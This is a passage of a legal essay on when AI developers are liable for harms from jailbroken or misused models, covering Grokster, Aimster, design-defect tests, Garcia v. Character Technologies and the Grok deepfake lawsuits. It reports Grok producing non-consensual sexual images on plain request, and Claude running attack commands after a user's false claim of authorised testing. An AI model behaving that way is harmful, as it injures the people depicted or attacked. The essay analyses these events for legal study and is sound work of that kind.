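| "Primarily designed" for wrongdoing (section 1201) | What the maker mainly built the product to do | The maker is usually safe, but someone who retrains the model for crime may not be |
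| "Marketed" for wrongdoing (section 1201) | How the seller and its partners promote the product | The result depends on the advertising, even if the product has many lawful uses |

Minnesota has gone further, with a law that applies largely regardless of the developer's purpose. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that since 1 August 2026 the state has banned apps and websites that allow users to generate sexualised images of people without their consent, with fines of $500,000. If "allow" covers images that a user can get only with a jailbreak, a developer with excellent safeguards could still break this law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises the law for not being narrowly tailored.

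Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department supported the suit. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The refusal leaves the law in force but doesn't settle whether it is valid.

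### Aimster and the cost of prevention

Two years before *Grokster*, the federal appeals court in Chicago took an approach that depended less on purpose. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, Judge Posner (2003) considered a service that let users of AOL's instant messaging swap files, mostly popular music. Aimster's software encrypted everything they exchanged, so its owner, John Deep, argued that he couldn't know what they were copying. Posner replied that wilful blindness counts as knowledge.

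Posner compared two businesses. A shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses is not an accomplice to prostitution, even if he knows which of his customers are prostitutes. The owner of a massage parlour is an accomplice if he knows that his staff sell only sex, even though they could give massages. Posner thought the Betamax resembled the dress and Aimster was closer to the massage parlour. Deep offered no evidence that anyone had ever used Aimster lawfully, and Aimster's tutorial gave only copyrighted music as examples of what to share.

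He then added a test for services that do have lawful uses. If the infringing uses are substantial, the provider must show that it would have been "disproportionately costly" to eliminate them or at least reduce them substantially. Deep failed this test too, because he had no evidence that the encryption added important value or saved much money. A court applying the test to a model would have to weigh the misuse a better classifier would stop against its expense and false positives. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, which has most of the information.

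In *Aimster and Optimal Targeting*, Levinson (2007) describes Posner as applying the economic theory of gatekeeper liability, under which the law targets someone well placed to stop other people's wrongs. But a company can't easily tell in advance what a judge will find disproportionate. The blog cmusings complained that Posner's vague weighing of costs and benefits would leave technology makers more uncertain.

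After *Cox*, Posner's cost test is no longer a separate ground for copyright liability, because failing to prevent infringement is no longer enough, however cheap prevention would have been. Wilful blindness is also less useful to plaintiffs than it was, because it proves only knowledge. Aimster would probably still lose, because Posner found that its tutorial invited users to infringe. *Cox* does not stop courts from weighing the cost of precautions in negligence cases, as they routinely do.

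### Three developers

Suppose three developers host similar models, and a criminal uses each one to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital. The first developer has strong classifiers, and the criminal spent weeks finding a jailbreak. Nothing suggests that this developer wanted the attack, so under the purpose view it is not responsible, no matter how many patients suffer.

The second developer has a crude filter that blocks a list of suspicious words. Its own tests show that the filter stops almost nothing, but the developer releases the model anyway because a better classifier would cost money and annoy customers. This developer is probably not responsible either. It knew that criminals would get through, but it didn't want them to, and the *Grokster* footnote prevents a court from finding it liable for the weak filter alone. The result could change if the hospital's lawyers found emails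 showing that managers kept the filter weak to attract people whom stricter rivals had banned. That would closely resemble StreamCast's pursuit of Napster's users.

The third developer advertises its model as "uncensored". That word doesn't prove much, because novelists, security researchers and people tired of mistaken refusals all have lawful reasons to want a model that refuses less. Sony's advertisements urged buyers to "build a library" of recordings, and the Court did not count this as encouraging infringement, because building a library was not necessarily unlawful. If the developer instead advertised ransomware with no questions asked, it could be responsible under the reasoning in *Grokster*, even if this criminal had never seen the advertisement.

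Since *Grokster* is a copyright case, the hospital could not rely on it directly. It would have to bring a tort claim for aiding and abetting, which state courts might define somewhat differently. But the evidence would be much the same, since both rules require a court to decide whether the developer joined in the user's wrong or merely failed to prevent it.

### The Grok images

Several lawsuits over Grok are now testing these ideas. In December 2025, xAI opened the chatbot's image tools to every user of the social network X. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs claim that people gave instructions such as "Remove her clothes." Their lawyers say that Grok produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women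 and minors around that time. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January 2026.

In these accounts, users asked Grok plainly, without a jailbreak, and it complied. The plaintiffs say the safeguard was missing, so they don't need to argue about attack success rates or how long a bypass should take.

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) began one of the cases in a California federal court in January. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that xAI knew the danger to women and girls but chose to "capitalize" on the demand for humiliating images. Three of the four current plaintiffs use X and found altered pictures of themselves there. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise images of her as a minor.

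Other plaintiffs have followed. AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp* describes a proposed class action from March 2026 on behalf of people whose childhood images Grok sexualised. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a plaintiff in another suit alleges xAI knowingly allows such images and trains Grok on them. In November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued over images altered to remove her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that after she reported the images, X hid them only from her. None of these claims has yet gone to trial.

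On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over these images. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the defendants removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win tens of millions of new users for a lagging product. In the complaint, the state's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues, "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, adds that the states accuse the company of falsely telling consumers it was protecting them.

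These allegations include all three kinds of evidence from *Grokster*: an appeal to a known demand, a lack of safeguards, and a commercial reason to want heavy use. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) also says that Musk "played into and promoted" the trend. If a court accepted all this, xAI would look much more like StreamCast than Cox.

The argument is still incomplete, because much nudity is lawful and a company that wants its model to produce it doesn't necessarily want the model to undress real people without their consent. The states try to answer this objection by alleging that spicy mode let users turn an existing photograph of a person into a sexual image. xAI can point out that it restricted the feature within weeks, although the plaintiffs will answer that it acted only after a global backlash.

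xAI has meanwhile blamed a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that in July the company took a man from South Carolina to court, accusing him of making child sexual abuse images with Grok. Its suit rests on the idea that the misuser is responsible, while the suits against it blame the company. Both could succeed, since the law can hold two parties responsible for the same injury.

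The judge in the January class action has so far ruled only on procedure, not on whether xAI is responsible. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, finding their fears of retaliation reasonable. The judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

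Even a final victory for the plaintiffs might not confirm the purpose view. Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection statutes, so they may win by showing that xAI misled people about safety. The individual plaintiffs can argue that xAI wronged them directly, because its own system made and posted the pictures. They would then not need to prove that xAI had encouraged anyone.

### The careless developer with good intentions

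A developer can cause serious harm without intending any. Suppose a start-up's founders sincerely hope that nobody will misuse their model, but a competitor is about to launch, so they release it without testing the classifier, which turns out to have been switched off. A criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital. Under the purpose view, the founders owe the patients nothing, because they neither encouraged the attack nor tailored the model for it.

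Defenders can reply that being an accomplice to somebody else's crime is serious and should require more than carelessness. A patient who objects to carelessness can sue for negligence instead. This reply has some support in *Grokster*, where Souter wrote that the Betamax decision was never meant to rule out "fault-based liability derived from the common law". But the reply works only if the purpose view is treated as a rule about accomplices. Someone who thinks a bad purpose should be the only ground for holding a developer responsible cannot use it, because they would have to reject the negligence claim too.

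A better argument for a purpose rule is that it removes one reason for developers to avoid testing their safeguards or reading users' conversations. Under this rule, a developer can record that its filter fails 60% of the time without becoming responsible for every crime that follows.

Yet a purpose rule also rewards companies for keeping their aims out of writing. StreamCast lost largely because its staff wrote down what they wanted. A company with better legal advice could pursue the same customers with the same weak filter and leave much less evidence. Courts can infer a purpose from conduct, but under the *Grokster* footnote they cannot infer it from the weak filter alone, which may be the only evidence an injured person can find.

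Weak safeguards are also poor evidence of what a developer wants. Most companies that release a bad classifier are probably in a hurry or saving money. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether its makers took proper care, and the goals it pursues as evidence of intent. That seems a more natural use of the evidence. The purpose view convincingly explains when a developer becomes an accomplice, but it leaves out carelessness, which is likely to cause most of the harm.

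### Safeguards as evidence of purpose

This view does not require safeguards to keep attacks below any particular success rate. A developer needs only to avoid appearing to want the misuse, and a mediocre safeguard built in good faith is usually enough. Whether a jailbreak takes five minutes or five months matters only if the difference is evidence of the developer's aims.

How a developer has treated a safeguard may therefore matter more than how strong the safeguard is. A company that switches off a working classifier just before a campaign for new users is harder to defend than one that never built a classifier. Refusing a cheap and effective fix could also count against a company, especially if its sales team knew that criminals were among its best customers. A fast repair counts in the developer's favor, because a company that wanted the misuse would have little reason to stop it.

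This view normally protects an open-weight developer as much as the staple-article rule does, even if the developer knows that some users will train the refusals away. But someone who removes the refusals from a published model and promotes the new version for fraud or ransomware could be responsible both for encouraging the misuse and for tailoring the model to it.

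## The view that an easily bypassed safeguard is a design defect

Product liability gives injured people a claim that does not depend on what the maker wanted. Patients hurt when a criminal used a model to attack their hospital would have to show that the developer left out a better safeguard, that the safeguard was worth its cost, and that it would probably have stopped the attack. On this view, a safeguard that users can easily bypass is like a petrol tank that bursts in a minor collision. The carmaker has to design for collisions because it knows they will happen, even though it does not want them.

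### From strict liability to a comparison of designs

In the early twentieth century, an American who sued over a dangerous product usually had to prove that its maker had been negligent. Henderson and Twerski (2023), in *Drug Design Liability*, describe courts as struggling until mid-century to replace negligence with strict liability, under which even a careful maker is liable. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, endorsed strict liability in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts, which makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. A Restatement summarizes judge-made law and binds only courts that have adopted it, but Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that it often has much the same effect as a statute.

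Strict liability is simple for manufacturing defects. If one bottle leaves the factory with a crack, a court can compare it with the sound bottles. A design defect affects every unit, so the court needs another standard. The American Law Institute's comments on section 402A used the expectations of an ordinary consumer. A car that catches fire while parked clearly fails that test. But most people don't know how a petrol tank should behave in a collision at 50 miles an hour, and they are even less likely to know how many hours it should take to find a jailbreak.

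In 1998 the Institute adopted a different test for most design cases, in section 2(b) of its Third Restatement. According to a course outline from NYU Law (2014), a design is defective when "the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving out the alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts decide this with the risk-utility test, which counts any loss of usefulness against the alternative.

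Ball describes this as closer to negligence than to strict liability. Companies that merely sell the product still face strict liability. A start-up that sells a chatbot built on another company's defective model can be liable for a defect it had no way to find.

The commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* calls section 2(b) "by far the most controversial single provision", because it requires plaintiffs in most design cases to show that a safer design was available at the time of sale. Bradley's *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2014) quotes one critic who thought the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law", and another who suspected its drafters of siding with special interests. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted it, reply in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that most American courts already required an alternative design, and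 that consumer expectations are unworkable as the only test.

States still apply different tests, which matters because so many of the AI suits are in Florida and California. The Florida Supreme Court rejected section 2(b) in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test. California plaintiffs can use either test, but judges reserve consumer expectations for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience. Under California's risk-utility test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer would have to defend its classifier settings with its own data, much as Posner expected Aimster to do.

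It is hard to predict what the consumer-expectations test would require of a chatbot. An ordinary person might expect it never to help someone attack a hospital, especially if the company advertises it as safe, in which case every successful jailbreak would reveal a defect. But people who have read about jailbreaks for years may expect very little of safeguards, and the industry's poor record would then lower the standard developers have to meet. The risk-utility test avoids both results.

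### Why a warning or a term of use is not enough

Developers' terms of use typically forbid crime, so a company might argue that it has told its users what not to do. The comments on section 402A supported this kind of argument. They allowed a seller to assume that people would read and obey an adequate warning, and a product that was safe when used that way was not considered defective. The Institute abandoned that position in the Third Restatement, under which a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product can't rely on a warning instead.

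The Supreme Court of Texas applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre warned against ever doing this and showed a worker flying through the air. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld his verdict against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence that a safer design for the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion. People overlook or ignore warnings even when their own safety is at stake.

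A warning is even less useful against a criminal. It works by telling people about a danger they want to avoid, and someone who asks a model for ransomware wants to cause the damage. The hospital's patients couldn't act on the terms of use because they never saw them. OpenAI was in a somewhat better position when a user sued over health advice, because the person at risk could at least read the company's warning. According to scenarica, in *The Warning Label*, a spokesperson answered that OpenAI's terms tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance.

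Terms of use help a developer justify banning an account or suing a user, but they don't count as a substitute for a classifier the developer could reasonably have installed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on chatbot design came from a case that did not involve a jailbreak. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to AI characters, and Sewell had become attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, where engineers had first developed the technology.

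The company's main arguments for dismissing the case were that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred claims over harmful words, and that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to intangible ideas (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim based on them.

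On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and cited a case in which a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's stabbing. That claim failed because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. But a Florida court had allowed a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver to bring a product claim over the ride-hailing app, because that claim was about how the app worked.

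Conway therefore separated Garcia's complaints about content from her complaints about design. Berbari and Laws explain in *From Code to Courtroom* that the characters' remarks could not support a product claim. Garcia could, however, sue over the app's failure to confirm users' ages and its lack of a way to exclude indecent content. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Conway linked the two by writing that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from such defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

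Both missing features were safeguards, so the ruling is useful to people harmed by jailbreaks. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that plaintiffs increasingly focus their complaints on guardrails, default settings and procedures for passing worrying conversations to a human, while defendants describe the same cases as attacks on speech.

Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the distinction between an app's defects and its expression makes no sense. He says nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and that an app's design is itself part of its developer's expression. He adds that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court weakened that point in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law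 requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

The broader objection is stronger, because almost any complaint about a chatbot's words can be reframed as a complaint about the filter that failed to stop them. If reframing is enough to get around the protection for content, that protection disappears. But this is less of a problem in a jailbreak case than in *Garcia*, because the developer has already decided that its model should not help with ransomware and has built a safeguard to prevent it. A court can assess how well the safeguard works without deciding for itself which ideas are too dangerous to express. The speech argument is weaker still when a model acts as an agent and runs the commands itself, as Claude did in Mexico.

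Conway also allowed claims against Google as the maker of a component. Goldman feared that this could make any company liable for supplying a model for someone else's app, and lead such companies to stop supplying them. Rinkerman describes a narrower rule. A supplier is liable if its component was itself defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. A company that only sold access to a model without defects would resemble Ng's motor manufacturer and should not be liable.

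No higher court reviewed the ruling. In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal before the case ended, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. According to scenarica, the settlement was one of a group covering cases in four states. Nobody proved that Character.AI was defective, and the ruling remains one trial judge's view of allegations that she had to assume were true.

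### How far other courts treat AI as a product

Lawyers disagree about what Conway decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, write that the court agreed with Garcia that the app was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open when the case settled. The first reading is closer to the wording of the order, but the second fairly reflects that the case never reached a jury.

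Several other courts have declined to treat all software as a service. In 2023, the federal judge handling hundreds of claims that social media had harmed children examined the platforms feature by feature, including their age checks and screen-time limits, and found several features similar enough to ordinary goods for product claims to proceed. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, say that courts ask whether a particular feature works like a familiar product component, control system or safety mechanism. A classifier fits that description well. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a federal court in Kansas allowed a product claim over a driver-verification system that had approved an applicant whose photograph did not match the licence. A federal court in Illinois wrote in *Beyer v. DraftKings* (2025) that the status of software and AI "must be treated thoughtfully".

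These cases concern apps that ordinary people use, and none decides the status of a large language model on its own. Some rulings and laws also go the other way. A California state judge held in October 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but let negligence claims against them continue. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for negligence in designing and running their platforms, so plaintiffs can win even if a court rejects their argument that a platform is a product. Berbari and Laws note that statutes in Tennessee and Ohio limit product liability to tangible things. A court in either state would struggle to apply this view to a hosted model unless the legislature changed the definition.

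National Law Review reports that in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order only put the cases under one judge. McWaters and Stubblefield nonetheless regard the official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as further evidence that courts are willing to accept product claims against AI. According to *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), OpenAI supported the coordination, and Matthew Raine, whose own case has yet to produce a ruling on defect, opposed it. OpenAI would probably not have supported coordination if it had thought that this conceded that product claims can be brought against AI.

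A federal ruling in another ChatGPT case was also procedural. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in April Judge Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which includes a strict liability claim, while a related state case went ahead.

A more direct answer may come from Florida. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one". Joshi anticipates this argument in the complaint, noting that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product. That is rhetorically effective but doesn't show that section 402A applies, since banks also call savings accounts products and people don't sue over them under that section.

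Legislators could settle whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define them as products and allow people to sue over them in federal court. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 already treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

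### A worked example

Once a court accepts that a model is a product, the case depends on the costs and benefits of a better safeguard. In an invented example, a developer hosts a model without a classifier, and criminals successfully misuse it 40 times a year, causing $2 million of harm each time. A classifier would reduce the misuses to 4 a year and cost $15 million a year, including the value of the lawful requests it would block. It would prevent 36 misuses and $72 million of harm a year, so omitting it looks like a design defect.

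The developer could add a second classifier, which would reduce the remaining 4 misuses to 3. It would cost $20 million and save $2 million, so omitting it is not a defect, even though adding it would have spared one victim a year.

| Safeguard (invented figures) | Successful misuses a year | Harm prevented | Cost | Harm per misuse at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 40 reduced to 4 | $72 million | $15 million | About $417,000 |
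| Second classifier | 4 reduced to 3 | $2 million | $20 million | $20 million |

A court has to examine what each safeguard adds, or it will end up requiring some that do much more harm than good. A plaintiff's lawyer might present the two classifiers as a single alternative design that would prevent $74 million of harm at a cost of $35 million, but almost all of the benefit comes from the first classifier.

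The same figures matter for causation, because the plaintiff must show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented this injury. The first classifier would stop nine misuses in ten, which helps the plaintiff show this. The second would stop only one in four of those that remain, so a plaintiff who relied on it would need specific evidence about the attack. A developer can use the same reasoning if its logs show that the criminal spent weeks developing an unusual technique, because the attack may have been among the one in ten that the first classifier would have missed.

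The burden of a safeguard is harder to establish in a real case than in an invented example. The company's accounts show the computing bill, but the loss from a blocked request depends on whether the user rephrased it, gave up or went to a competitor. When a customer gets the same help from a competitor, the developer loses business but the public loses almost nothing, and a court should count only the public's loss. The estimate of the harm a safeguard prevents needs a similar correction, because a criminal may turn to another model when one refuses.

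According to National Law Review, some AI developers may also argue that nobody can trace a model's answer to a specific piece of programming, so nobody can identify the part that should have been different. This is a reasonable objection to a claim that the developer should have trained the model better, but it is much less persuasive against a claim about a classifier, which is a separate system. The alternative design is then the same model with a better classifier, and an expert can test both designs with the same set of requests.

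### Rare catastrophes, hindsight and rivals

The example assumes that someone can count the misuses and estimate the harm. For common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, a court could get reasonable estimates from the developer's logs and from insurers. Such estimates would be harder to get for a rare catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the second classifier would also slightly reduce the yearly probability of a $10 billion attack. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million a year on average. Together with the $2 million from ordinary misuses, the benefit would be $12 million, which is less than the $20 million cost. A reduction of 0.2 percentage points would raise the total benefit to $22 million, and omitting the classifier would then be a defect.

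Nobody can currently measure such a difference. Ball writes that the field lacks good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, and often lacks even a definition of it. Two honest experts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier, which makes the risk-utility test least reliable for the attacks that people fear most. Ball also argues that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent these disasters, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend not to think about them. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra.

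Another problem is that juries judge a design after it has failed. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published an experiment about a city's precautions against flooding. About three-quarters of the participants deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking them.

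A jailbreak is especially likely to produce this effect. Once a lawyer has put the successful prompt on a screen, the gap looks obvious, and the developer has usually closed it by then. But before the attack, the developer had to defend against every prompt that anyone might try. Jurors also see the injured patient but not the security researchers whose work a stricter classifier would have blocked. Section 2(b) offers some protection, since a judge can dismiss a case if the plaintiff has no workable alternative. A judge can also require the plaintiff's expert to test the proposed classifier on lawful requests as well as on the successful prompt.

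Repairing a safeguard may create evidence against the developer. Federal courts don't allow a plaintiff to prove a defect by showing that the maker later fixed it, although they may admit the repair as evidence if the maker denies that it was feasible. California's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases since 1974, reasoning that a mass producer would be foolish to leave a product dangerous merely to avoid helping a plaintiff. That reasoning seems right for hosted models, because a developer that left a known jailbreak open would invite many more lawsuits than it avoided.

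A plaintiff can also point to a rival whose model is harder to jailbreak, which makes it difficult for the defendant to argue that nobody knows how to build a stronger safeguard. This evidence is valuable because an injured patient can't train a classifier to prove that it would have worked. But it only shows that the safeguard was feasible. The rival may have few customers in cybersecurity, so it may lose much less business when it blocks their requests. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 blocks even some debugging, and a court that treated it as the industry's minimum would impose one company's caution on everyone. Such a ruling might also make developers reluctant to try stricter safeguards or publish the results. It is fairest to treat a rival's classifier as a possible alternative whose benefits and drawbacks still have to be worked out for the defendant's model.

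### Every safeguard that is worth its cost

This view has no fixed maximum attack success rate. A model with a 10% rate could be acceptable if it can help only with petty fraud but defective if it can help shut down hospitals, because each successful attack then does much more harm. A universal jailbreak also counts far more toward a finding of defect than minor jailbreaks, which hardly count.

The required level also rises as safeguards become cheaper. If the cost of the second classifier fell from $20 million to $1 million, leaving it out would become a defect even though the model and its users had not changed. Courts assess a design as of the time of sale, so a maker is normally not liable for leaving out safeguards invented later. But the developer of a hosted model arguably supplies it anew with every request, and so would have to keep its safeguards up to date.

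Criminals can leave out a classifier released with an open-weight model, so including one would prevent little misuse and would not justify much expense. A plaintiff would have to propose a safeguard that users can't easily remove, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or argue that the developer should have offered the model only as a hosted service. Courts are usually reluctant to accept a different kind of product as an alternative design. They would also have to consider what the public loses when people can no longer run and study the model themselves. An open-weight model could therefore be much easier to misuse than a hosted one and still not be defective.

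A hosted developer has more safeguards to choose from and must adopt each one that prevents more harm than it costs. If it has done so, the jailbreaks that still succeed don't make its model defective. In the example, four misuses would still succeed, causing $8 million of harm a year, and the victims could recover nothing from the developer under this test.

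## The views that developers owe reasonable care, or should pay regardless of fault

Under the risk-utility test, the victims of the last four misuses recover nothing. A negligence rule would let them challenge how the developer tested the classifier, whom it allowed to use the model, and how quickly it acted on warnings. Under full strict liability, the developer would pay all of them however careful it had been. American law already holds people who blast with dynamite strictly liable, and some writers want a similar rule for developers of the most capable models.

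### Teaching a thief to code

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly by imagining how a general rule of strict liability would apply to developers of useful models. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. The skill is lawful, but teaching it helped to cause the theft, and under strict liability the wallet's owner would have to prove little more than that. In another, a model makes sending e-mail so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Ramakrishnan expects virtually every court to refuse to make either developer pay.

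A supporter of strict liability could reply that the rule should apply only when users get past a safeguard, which nobody did with the coding teacher. But developers receive only part of the benefit their models produce, so a rule that charges them for all the harm would still make them too cautious. Ramakrishnan gives the example of people asking about safe doses of a common medicine. Most want to avoid an overdose, but a few want to take one. A developer that must pay for every overdose will make its model refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for every successful jailbreak would have a reason to widen its safety margin.

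He also thinks the risk is difficult to insure. Unlike the maker of software for self-driving cars, the maker of a general-purpose model can't list most of the ways in which people might misuse it. California's Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), when it refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for the dangers of other companies' products. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against every unknown hazard in the products people might combine with their parts.

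Ramakrishnan also rejects the opposite extreme, that a model's developer should never pay for misuse, as "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He cites Andrew Ng as an example of people in the industry who seem to hold this view. But he leaves open how far the liability should go. Judges sometimes rule that a business has no duty to prevent misuse by its customers. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that buyers hold a driving licence. Under negligence law, a judge could treat a developer like the car dealer and dismiss the case, or let a jury decide whether the developer's classifier was good enough.

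In a footnote, he considers a user who dies by suicide after getting dangerous information. He thinks the developer should not be immune if it lacked readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. On this view, leaving out a standard safeguard can be negligent. The example doesn't settle whether a developer should be liable if it installed the standard safeguard and a criminal defeated it within hours.

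### Whether a jailbroken answer is a malfunction

Because the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's files, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A plaintiff who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

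The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury may infer carelessness, because barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them properly. In Ramakrishnan's main examples, a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide or confirms a psychotic user's delusions, and the user is not trying to defeat a safeguard.

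He suggests several definitions of a malfunction, and they give different results for a jailbreak. One covers behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. This definition might not cover jailbreaks that work by deception. In the Mexican case, the user falsely claimed to be doing authorised testing, and a human contractor who believed that claim would probably lack the intent required for a crime. Another definition covers behaviour that violates society's clear expectations of safety, but it is hard to say what people expect of a model under deliberate attack.

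A third definition covers behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions. Every jailbroken answer would qualify, even a minor one of a kind the classifier blocks only as a safety margin. A developer could then perversely reduce its liability by deciding to block less. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, writes that harm caused by AI "is not necessarily a malfunction", and warns against a rule that in effect taxes developers for falling short of perfection.

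The reason for the doctrine is a better guide to what it should cover than any of the definitions. A malfunction is useful evidence of carelessness only if it seldom happens to careful developers. If even the most careful developer can't stop every jailbreak, a successful one is weak evidence of carelessness. But if a model refuses to write ransomware and then writes it when the user asks again, carelessness is a reasonable inference. The doctrine should probably cover a refusal that fails at the first attempt to get around it, but not one that a specialist took weeks to defeat.

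Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial losses. Developers would have to take care not to release AI agents that commit what would be fraud or another intentional wrong if a human did it. He would not extend the duty to everyone who enables fraud, because then any programming teacher could be sued. Claude executed commands itself, so under his rule the Mexican taxpayer would have a better claim than if Claude had only explained how to attack a network.

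### The case for paying regardless of fault

A developer decides how capable to make a model, which safeguards to build and whether to release it, while the people a jailbroken model might hurt have no say in these decisions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares them to someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's blasting or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions, because both activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes the same comparison. Anthropic's statement that it is probably impossible to make a model fully robust supports this argument, because it implies that some risk remains even when a developer is careful.

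Fault is also hard to prove. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson 2024) argues that AI is so unpredictable that courts will struggle to decide which harms a developer should have foreseen. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that liability should be the main way of governing the most advanced AI, and Weil has argued elsewhere that carelessness is hard to connect to an injury. If a developer skipped a month of testing and a criminal later found a jailbreak, patients suing for negligence would have to show that the missing month would have exposed that weakness or led to a safeguard that stopped the attack. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the model helped to cause the attack.

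According to Ramakrishnan, courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. This inference would help the patients if skipping the tests was plainly careless, but less if the decision was defensible.

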